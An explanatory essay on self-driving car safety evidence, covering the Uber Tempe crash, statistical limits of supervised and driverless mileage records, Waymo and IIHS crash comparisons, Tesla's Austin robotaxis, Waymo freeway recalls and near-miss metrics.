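| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Safety driver steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

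The car was about 350 feet away when its system first detected the pedestrian. It could have stopped in about 175 feet by slowing at 12 feet per second every second, the rate used in the earlier example with a following car, so ordinary braking would have been enough if it had started about 2.7 seconds before impact. The system recognized the danger a second and a half after that, which makes this a case of late recognition despite the early detection.

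### Why early detection did not help

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its label, which suggested a likely goal. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

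The software needs more than one position to detect movement. Suppose a person walks across a road at 4 feet per second. After one second of tracking, the software has two positions 4 feet apart and can work out where the person is heading. If the label then changes, the software uses only the latest position, so the person appears to be standing still. If the new label lasts, the software can measure movement again, but if that label is vehicle or bicycle, it also assumes that the object will follow its lane.

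Herzberg kept walking to the right, while the system's predictions switched between her standing still and her traveling straight ahead in the next lane. Neither prediction had her crossing the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan was no longer possible.

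The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from their measured movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. If the safety driver had braked in time, a company using the narrower reading of California's new rule could have left the takeover out of its failure reports.

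### The delay before braking

Uber had limited both how hard its system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. The maximum was 7 meters per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over during that second, but the system gave no alert.

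After the delay, the system would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and begin slowing gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers. In terms of the threshold model, Uber accepted more misses by the software in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to catch the misses.

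Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the car had started braking fully 1.2 seconds before impact, it might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed than 39 mph.

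### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car's speed was near the upper limit for the pedestrian feature. But Thatcham Research, in the UK, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

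Until the fall of 2017, Uber had two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the safety driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers, told Wired that companies typically used solo drivers only with more mature software, and that his colleagues in driver training were "very uneasy". Cruise used two people (Fortune, 2019).

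Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban, and the company retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

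The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That figure seems low, because the investigators apparently subtracted the car's stopping time from the time left before impact, but a car covers less ground while braking than at constant speed. A calculation using stopping distance gives the driver about 2.6 seconds.

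Even so, attention might not have been enough, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed.

### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

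The investigators did not include the software's errors in the probable cause. They expected a system under development to fail, so they asked what Uber had in place to catch the failures. On that view, removing the second person and Volvo's emergency braking mattered as much as the labeling problem.

The report makes six recommendations:

- The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, should require safety self-assessments from companies that test on public roads, and should evaluate them.
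- Arizona should require an application that includes a plan for inattentive drivers, and should have experts review it before granting a permit. These are two separate recommendations.
- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish introducing a formal system for managing safety.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking on. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

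### What the takeover counts had shown

Uber's takeover rate had looked bad for at least a year. Morris (2017) reports leaked figures showing one takeover every 0.8 miles in early March 2017, slightly worse than in January. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports one every 0.67 miles on one Arizona route and one every 1.3 miles on another. Uber said its count could include routine handovers near the end of a trip. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, thought the figures suggested that drivers regularly intervened out of caution.

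By March 2018, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018). Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per disengagement in California, about 430 times Uber's target, but it had counted only reportable disengagements. If Uber's figure covered every kind of disengagement, Waymo's Phoenix study is a fairer comparison, and the gap shrinks to about 16-fold, less than the difference between the two crews in the earlier example.

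Caution probably doesn't explain all of Uber's high rate, though. The company's documents described specific weaknesses, such as trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles. Uber also separately counted more serious takeovers, which it called "critical". SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber’s self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017) puts these at about one every 200 miles. They included cases where the system handed back control and cases where the driver prevented a likely collision.

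One critical takeover every 200 miles is 5,000 per million miles. If one in 100 of those would have ended in contact without a driver, the car would have had 50 contacts per million miles, almost seven times the estimate for Waymo's cars in Phoenix. The one in 100 is an assumption, and the software had changed by the time of the crash, but the critical takeovers were good evidence that Uber's car depended heavily on its driver.

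Takeover counts are still useful. A very high count can't give the risk of driving unsupervised, but it is a good reason for a company to investigate and strengthen supervision. Uber instead cut the number of people in the car from two to one. The trend could have encouraged that decision, since going from 0.8 miles per takeover to nearly 13 would look like great progress if the two figures were comparable.

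### Collisions and internal warnings

Uber's collision record showed little sign of the danger to pedestrians. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, passing pedestrians vandalized the car. The test car hit something in only two cases. It struck a bent post in one, and in the other it hit a parked car after the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

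Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, sent executives a much more alarming account. In his email, quoted by The Information, he wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. According to Fortune (2018), he also wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

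That works out to 67 collisions per million miles, about 20 times the rate of actual contacts for Waymo's supervised cars in Phoenix. At the 84,000 miles a week that Uber was claiming in late 2017, that rate would mean five or six collisions a week, which doesn't fit with a total of 37 in a year and a half. Miller may have included damage that happened during manual driving.

Packt reports that Miller had also urged Uber to investigate a near-crash in November 2017, and was told that such incidents "happen all of the time". According to Smart Cities Dive, he also said that one car had driven on a sidewalk. There had also been public warnings. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco in 2016, and that the company blamed a safety driver before it emerged that the system was at fault.

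None of these warnings identified the fault that reset Herzberg's predicted path. But investigating individual failures was more likely to uncover such a fault than collecting another month of totals. Miller asked for a second person in every car and a much smaller fleet. Either change would have reduced the risk, even if nobody knew which fault would come next.

### Two safeguards, one failure

The Tempe crash shows that a car can detect a person early and still recognize the danger too late, and that the software and the safety driver can fail together. Uber's system relied on the driver to handle the emergency, but she was watching her phone. She had seen the car complete the same route many times, and she spent about a third of this trip looking down.

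One crash can't show how often Uber's cars recognized pedestrians too late. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The cars may have recognized some of those pedestrians late too, but not hit them because the driver braked or the pedestrian was already out of the way. Uber published no count of such cases, so the late recognition in Tempe could have been one of very few or one of hundreds.

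## Why few collisions do not settle safety

Uber's test cars hit something in only two recorded incidents in the year and a half before the Tempe crash, and they always had a safety driver on board. That record reflects the car and driver together, so no number of supervised miles can show that the car would rarely hit things on its own. Driverless miles can show this, but it takes hundreds of millions of them to learn much about the rate of deaths.

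### Adding more supervised miles

Suppose two companies each drive 100 million miles with safety drivers, and each has 100 collisions. Company A's drivers prevented another 50 collisions, while Company B's drivers, who are as good as the cautious crew in the earlier example, prevented another 9,900.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with a safety driver on board | 100 | 100 |
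| Collisions that takeovers prevented | 50 | 9,900 |
| Supervised collision rate per million miles | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupervised risk per million miles | 1.5 | 100 |

After 100 million miles, both companies know their supervised collision rate quite precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 per million miles. Another 100 million miles would narrow the interval, but the two records would still look the same and would not show that Company B's car is 67 times more dangerous without its driver.

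A bad supervised record is more informative than a good one. If a car often collides even with someone there to stop it, it would probably do at least as badly alone. The exception is a collision caused by the safety driver, as when one of Uber's drivers swerved into a parked car.

The car may also drive differently when it has a safety driver. The website Understanding Robots points out that making a car drive smoothly and confidently is easier when a human is ready to correct its mistakes. A company might let a car turn into tighter gaps in traffic with a safety driver than without one.

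### How many miles without a death

To see what driverless miles can show, suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or very nearly e^(−*pn*). If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so an analyst can rule out *p* with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives *pn* = 3.0, and therefore

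95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / *n*

A car with no collisions in 50,000 miles could still have a rate of up to 60 collisions per million miles. California requires only 50,000 test miles before an ordinary-sized car can go driverless. Because a human driver supervises those miles, the upper limit applies only to the car and driver together.

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, the figure RAND published in 2016. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common outcomes. The table's death rate is the national one that Zhao and colleagues take from RAND, and the other rates are the human benchmarks Waymo uses for the cities where it operates.

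| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show that a car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A single death raises the last requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving. In RAND's example, a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles to show it. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the car about 43, and chance could easily produce a smaller gap.

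### Starting with other evidence

Zhao and colleagues argue that a company can shorten the test if it already has good reason to think its car is safe. For example, the car might have a simple backup system, separate from its machine-learning software, that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods and add evidence from simulation and from the history of similar systems.

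In the paper's main example, a company is 90% confident before road testing that its car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The company doesn't have to specify how dangerous the car would be in the remaining 10% of cases. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favorable assumption for those cases. If testing records no deaths, that assumption is that the car is only just worse than human drivers, because such a small difference is the hardest to detect by driving.

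The excellent car would have about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the barely unacceptable one would have a 47% chance. Driving that distance without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds that the car is excellent, from 9:1 to 19:1. That is 95% confidence, so the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

But the company had most of that confidence before the car had driven a mile. If it had started with only 10% confidence, it would need 476 million miles, more than in RAND's calculation. Starting at 50%, it would need about 273 million. A company that claims 90% starting confidence when its evidence justifies only 50% would stop testing after 69 million miles and announce 95% confidence, when it should have only 68%. The road test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because there would be no deaths on record whether the right starting figure was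 90% or 50%.

Zhao and colleagues designed the method to avoid unjustified optimism, and it can require very many miles of driving once people have died. After 43 deaths, a company that started with 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles to support the claim that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. They also warn that an assumption that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another, so analysts shouldn't reuse it without checking.

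### New software and new roads

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but companies keep updating their software and expanding to new cities. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence an old driving record provides after such a change. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, that record gives 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers.

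| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles of testing. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more testing than the old one did from the start, because the company began with 90% confidence that the old version was excellent but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If engineers can directly justify the same 90% confidence in the new version, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

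The same numbers apply when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city that the company believes is no more dangerous than the old one. Favaro and colleagues at Waymo treat the decision to release new software as a prediction, and the driverless record of earlier versions is only one part of the evidence.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These approximate counts are calculated from the differences it publishes.

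| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes from the reports that federal rules require, including crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for non-freeway roads in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

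Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because, nationally, an estimated 32% of them go unreported to police. This share may differ from city to city, but even without the correction, Waymo would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The other two benchmarks are not corrected for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

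The largest difference is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. In the 2019 simulations, takeovers most often prevented collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, so this danger can easily be missing from a supervised collision record. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, 9 against a predicted 13, were too few to show a difference.

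A collision total without mileage can also make self-driving cars look more dangerous than they are. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. But the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the number of accidents per million miles was falling.

### An outside check

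The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing the many duplicates and events such as scrapes in parking garages left 736 crashes involving several companies' cars.

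Most of these crashes were so minor that a human driver would never have told the police about them. The three researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, and at least two of them had to agree. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, because a light bump to a sensor can disable an otherwise undamaged self-driving car. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable, and compared the rate of such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas.

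Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers' 4.06, as Smart Cities Dive also reports. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that they had 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

The researchers judged fewer than one in five of the driverless Waymo crashes reportable. Those judgments are subjective and rely on accounts written by companies. But the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded nearly half of the remaining crashes for Waymo's rate to be as high as the human one.

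Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison, and only for driverless operation, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a supervised collision rate for any company. About a third of the crashes they judged reportable happened outside driverless operation. They counted a crash as automated even if a safety driver took over at the last moment to try to avoid it, so a late takeover did not remove the crash from the system's record.

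In Austin, however, Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, apparently because the company had driven so little there. If it had driven 250,000 miles, for example, human drivers would have had about one crash over the same distance, and a single extra crash would have doubled Waymo's rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

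Jacobs also mentions some differences between the two groups that could affect the comparison:

- Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with low speed limits, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles were without passengers, so there were fewer people in the cars to be injured.
- The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody has good mileage figures for such drivers.

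The slow streets partly explain why Waymo's crashes were less severe, but not why its overall crash rate was lower, since minor collisions are also common on slow streets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Which outcomes the record settles

There is very good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. Waymo and IIHS reached nearly the same figure by different methods, although both relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The difference between the cars and human drivers is much too large to be due to chance.

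Favaro and colleagues explain why crashes of middling severity give the best comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. A self-driving fleet has excellent data on minor bumps, but human drivers don't report most of theirs. Human data are good for the worst crashes, but the fleet has had too few of those for a useful comparison. They call this problem the credibility paradox.

The evidence on serious injuries has become fairly strong, though it is more limited in individual cities. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles over 67 million miles. By the formula above, the true rate there is unlikely to exceed 0.045 per million miles, well below the benchmark of 0.15. Waymo also reports none in Atlanta and presents this as a 100% reduction, but it covered only 8.6 million miles there, so the true rate could be as high as 0.35, above the benchmark of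 0.22.

The death rate is much less certain. Waymo's totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so we can't tell how many of the three worst crashes were fatal. A crash also stays out of that group until Waymo obtains the police report. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show a death rate no higher than the human one, and that figure assumes the software never changed. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their sample of 50 million miles, but that result is consistent with a death rate more than five times the human one.

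Crashes that kill people are often similar to crashes that seriously injure them, so a 95% reduction in the two combined makes a death rate above the human one unlikely. But this infers the death rate from a related outcome, and a rare fault that causes only very severe crashes could still push it above the human rate. The national death rate is also a poor standard for city streets because it includes freeways and rural roads.

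### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

A crash count means little without mileage and information about supervision, as Tesla's service in Austin shows. Understanding Robots reports that Tesla began running a handful of driverless cars there in January 2026, while the rest of its Texas fleet still had a human monitor in the passenger seat. About 25 cars were driverless by April. Tesla later had 578 Model Y cars registered for the service in Texas, but it is unclear how many ran without a monitor. It also had 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

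According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during the Austin rollout. Engadget gives neither the number of crashes nor the mileage, so readers can't check the comparison. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage.

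Outsiders can estimate a fleet's mileage, but the crash rate they calculate depends heavily on their assumptions. Suppose a fleet has reported 15 crashes, and estimates of its mileage range from 1 million to 3 million. Its crash rate is then between 5 and 15 per million miles. If human drivers would have reported only half of those crashes to the police, the range becomes 2.5 to 7.5, which includes IIHS's human rate of 4.06. An analyst could honestly conclude either that the fleet is safer than human drivers or that it is nearly twice as dangerous.

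Even with better mileage figures, if the monitors prevented collisions, the record would understate how often the cars would collide without them. A monitor in the passenger seat is probably less able to prevent a collision than a safety driver at the wheel, but it is hard to say by how much. Tesla doesn't appear to have published a count of its monitors' interventions.

Combining monitored and driverless cars in one crash rate also causes confusion. Suppose the cars have 4 crashes per million miles with a monitor and 8 without. If 10% of the miles are driverless, the combined rate is 4.4. If that share grows to 80%, the rate rises to 7.2, although neither the software nor the monitors have changed. A combined rate based mostly on monitored miles would therefore have been a poor guide to the safety of the driverless service Tesla was about to expand.

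Understanding Robots takes the expansion as a credible sign that Tesla believes its cars are safe enough. The company knows far more about the cars than the public does, so its belief is some evidence of their safety, but it also has a strong commercial reason to expand. There is still no good public data on how the driverless cars have performed.

### Closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, where its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Neither Waymo's injury comparison nor the IIHS study would have predicted this, because both use human benchmarks that exclude freeways. The incidents also would not have raised Waymo's crash rate, because the company reported that none of them involved a collision.

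NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, describes 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began resuming the trips on June 25.

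AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing a later filing, reports eight more closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 6 and three on November 9. The DMV singled out two events. In one, three cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

The California DMV called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and the quoted parts of the DMV's statement don't describe any contact either. Waymo also says the events behind its new recall caused no reported collisions or injuries, according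 to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo's reply addresses whether the entries caused harm, but not how dangerous they were. Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per entry. Several cars sometimes entered the same zone, so the entries weren't fully independent and the evidence is even weaker.

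Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said in a statement that Smart Cities Dive quoted in July that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. That is good advice for isolated incidents, but the closed-lane entries recurred after Waymo had restricted freeway driving and changed its software. The cars also drove close to people working on the road, so the DMV had good reason to act before somebody was hit.

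The freeway fault also shows why an update needs its own evidence. The June software was supposed to make the cars recognize construction zones and slow down in them, but within four months they were entering closed lanes again. After the order, Waymo suspended driverless freeway service in other states too and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo is still testing on freeways with safety drivers. How often those drivers have to keep the car out of a closed lane will be more informative than the number of collisions.

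A car that passes a stopped school bus adds nothing to the collision count if no child is crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then moved off while the lights were still on. The Straits Times reports that federal investigators are looking at nearly 3,000 cars, and that most of the violations they are examining came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

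### Injuries without a collision

People can also get hurt when a car doesn't hit anything. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that Waymo and Zoox cars had injured dozens of test drivers in 2025, based on data from the US workplace safety agency. According to Engadget's summary, the drivers suffered sprains and whiplash, most often because the car had braked suddenly, in many cases for debris that wasn't there. Contractors at Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, also said its software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly.

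The data are incomplete, partly because the agency requires employers to report only some injuries. Engadget gives no mileage, so readers can't calculate a rate or compare the two companies.

Few of these injuries would appear in a collision record, even one that covered supervised testing. Waymo's injury comparison covers only crashes in which something touched its car. That makes the comparison with human drivers fair, because police data have the same limit, but it leaves out a passenger who hurts their neck when a driverless car brakes for no reason.

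A company can reduce these injuries by making the software wait for stronger evidence before it brakes hard. Uber did that with its one-second delay, which also made the car respond later when the obstacle was real.

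## How to count near misses and late recognition

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so a company can learn from them sooner. It first has to decide how close to a collision an event must come to count as a near miss. It also has to look for late recognition separately, because a safety driver who brakes early can turn a dangerous software mistake into an uneventful stop.

### Measuring how close it was

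The most common measure is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car that is 20 meters behind a stopped truck and approaching at 10 meters per second (22 mph) has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Analysts usually count an event if its lowest time to collision is below a threshold. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, cites thresholds of 1.25 seconds for stretches of road where traffic weaves between lanes, 1.5 seconds for predicting conflicts in real time, and 4 seconds for measures that add up risk over time.

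Required deceleration is how hard the approaching car must brake to avoid contact:

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

The car behind the truck has to brake at 2.5 meters per second squared (m/s²), which is ordinary braking. Laughter mentions 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, as a marker of hazardous braking.

When two paths cross, analysts can measure the time gap at the crossing point, which researchers call post-encroachment time:

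time gap = time when the second road user arrives − time when the first one leaves

If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car passes that spot 1.2 seconds later, the time gap is 1.2 seconds. Cutoffs vary, but analysts mostly study gaps of a few seconds or less. Time to collision can miss an event like this, because the car and pedestrian would never touch if both kept their speed and course.

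In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources on these measures and the sensors they depend on, and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. Basic time to collision suits cars following one another. The time gap suits crossings, including those with pedestrians and cyclists. It can be measured only after the second road user has passed, so it can be used to count near misses but not to decide when to brake.

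Time to collision also doesn't account for speed. A car one second from a wall needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s² if it is parking at 1 meter per second. At 60 mph it would need more than 13 m/s², which is beyond what its brakes can do. In a count based on time to collision alone, these two events would be equal.

Time to collision and required deceleration both miss a car that follows too closely at the same speed as the car ahead. The gap isn't shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Laughter analyzed 745,540 moments of car-following, recorded from the air on an expressway in Nanjing, and found that in 51% of them the following vehicle was no faster than the one ahead. In 7.6% of those moments, the two would have collided if the vehicle ahead had suddenly braked at 6 m/s² and the follower had taken a second to react before braking equally hard.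 A near-miss count leaves out this risk because these moments aren't near misses.

Small measurement errors can decide whether an event counts. With a gap of 10 meters and a closing speed of 7 meters per second, the time to collision is 1.43 seconds. If the sensors measure the closing speed as 6.5 meters per second, the time becomes 1.54 seconds, and the event is excluded from a count with a 1.5-second threshold.

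### A late recognition in numbers

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h (31 mph, or 13.9 meters per second) toward a ladder that has fallen onto the road. The brakes take effect half a second after the software recognizes the ladder. The distance the car needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car covers 7 meters during the delay. Ordinary braking at 3 m/s² then takes 32 meters, for a total of 39. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would instead take 12 meters, for a total of 19.

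| Distance when the software recognizes the ladder | Deceleration needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 2.5 m/s² | Ordinary stop |
| 39 m | 3.0 m/s² | Ordinary stop with nothing to spare |
| 30 m | 4.2 m/s² | Firm braking |
| 25 m | 5.3 m/s² | Hard braking and a near miss |
| 19 m | 8.0 m/s² | Emergency braking with nothing to spare |
| 15 m | 12.0 m/s² | Collision at about 18 mph |

Recognition is late if it comes when the car is less than 39 meters away. Recognition at 25 meters is 14 meters late, or about one second. The car can still stop, so there is no collision to record.

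How close a near miss looks depends partly on how hard the car brakes. If the car recognizes the ladder at 25 meters and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops 2 meters short, and its time to collision falls to 0.8 seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 6 meters short, and its time to collision falls only to 1.2 seconds. The software recognized the ladder equally late in both cases, but an analyst with a threshold of 1 second would count only the first.

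Suppose a safety driver notices the ladder and starts braking at 3 m/s² when the car is 45 meters away. The car stops about 13 meters short, and the time to collision never falls below 2.9 seconds, so the event doesn't count as a near miss by any of the usual thresholds. The company logs a takeover that looks precautionary, although the software might not have recognized the ladder until the car was 25 meters away, or at all. To find out, someone has to replay the perception log, the record of what the software detected and when.

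That check is simpler than a full counterfactual simulation because engineers only need to know whether the software had recognized the ladder by the time the car was 39 meters away. They don't need to model how other drivers would have reacted. By then the safety driver has only slowed the car from 31 to 28 mph, so the sensor data are almost the same as they would have been without the takeover. Closer to the ladder, the comparison becomes less reliable, because the slower car gives the software more time per meter to recognize the obstacle.

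### What to log

For each obstacle in the car's path, a company should log when the obstacle could first be seen, when the software correctly recognized it, and how much margin was left:

margin = distance at recognition − stopping distance with ordinary braking

A negative margin means late recognition. For the ladder recognized at 25 meters, the margin is −14 meters.

"Correctly" has to mean that the software had identified the hazard well enough to brake. In the Tempe crash, a log that recorded only the first detection would have shown ample time to brake, although Uber's software did not predict a collision until more than four seconds later.

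The moment the obstacle first became visible helps explain the delay. We can compare two events that both end with the car braking at 5.3 m/s².

| | Ladder on an open road | Ladder behind a parked van |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when it could first be seen | 80 m | 27 m |
| Distance at recognition | 25 m | 25 m |
| Time the software took | 4.0 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Margin | −14 m | −14 m |

On the open road, the ladder was in view for four seconds before the software recognized it, so engineers need to improve recognition. Behind the van, the software recognized the ladder about as quickly as could reasonably be expected. The car may have been going too fast for how far ahead it could see, or the situation may have been hard to avoid.

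Engineers can estimate when an obstacle first became visible by starting from a recorded frame where it is obvious and working backward through the sensor data. This method misses obstacles that neither the software nor the later analysis finds, so people should also check a sample of the recordings by eye.

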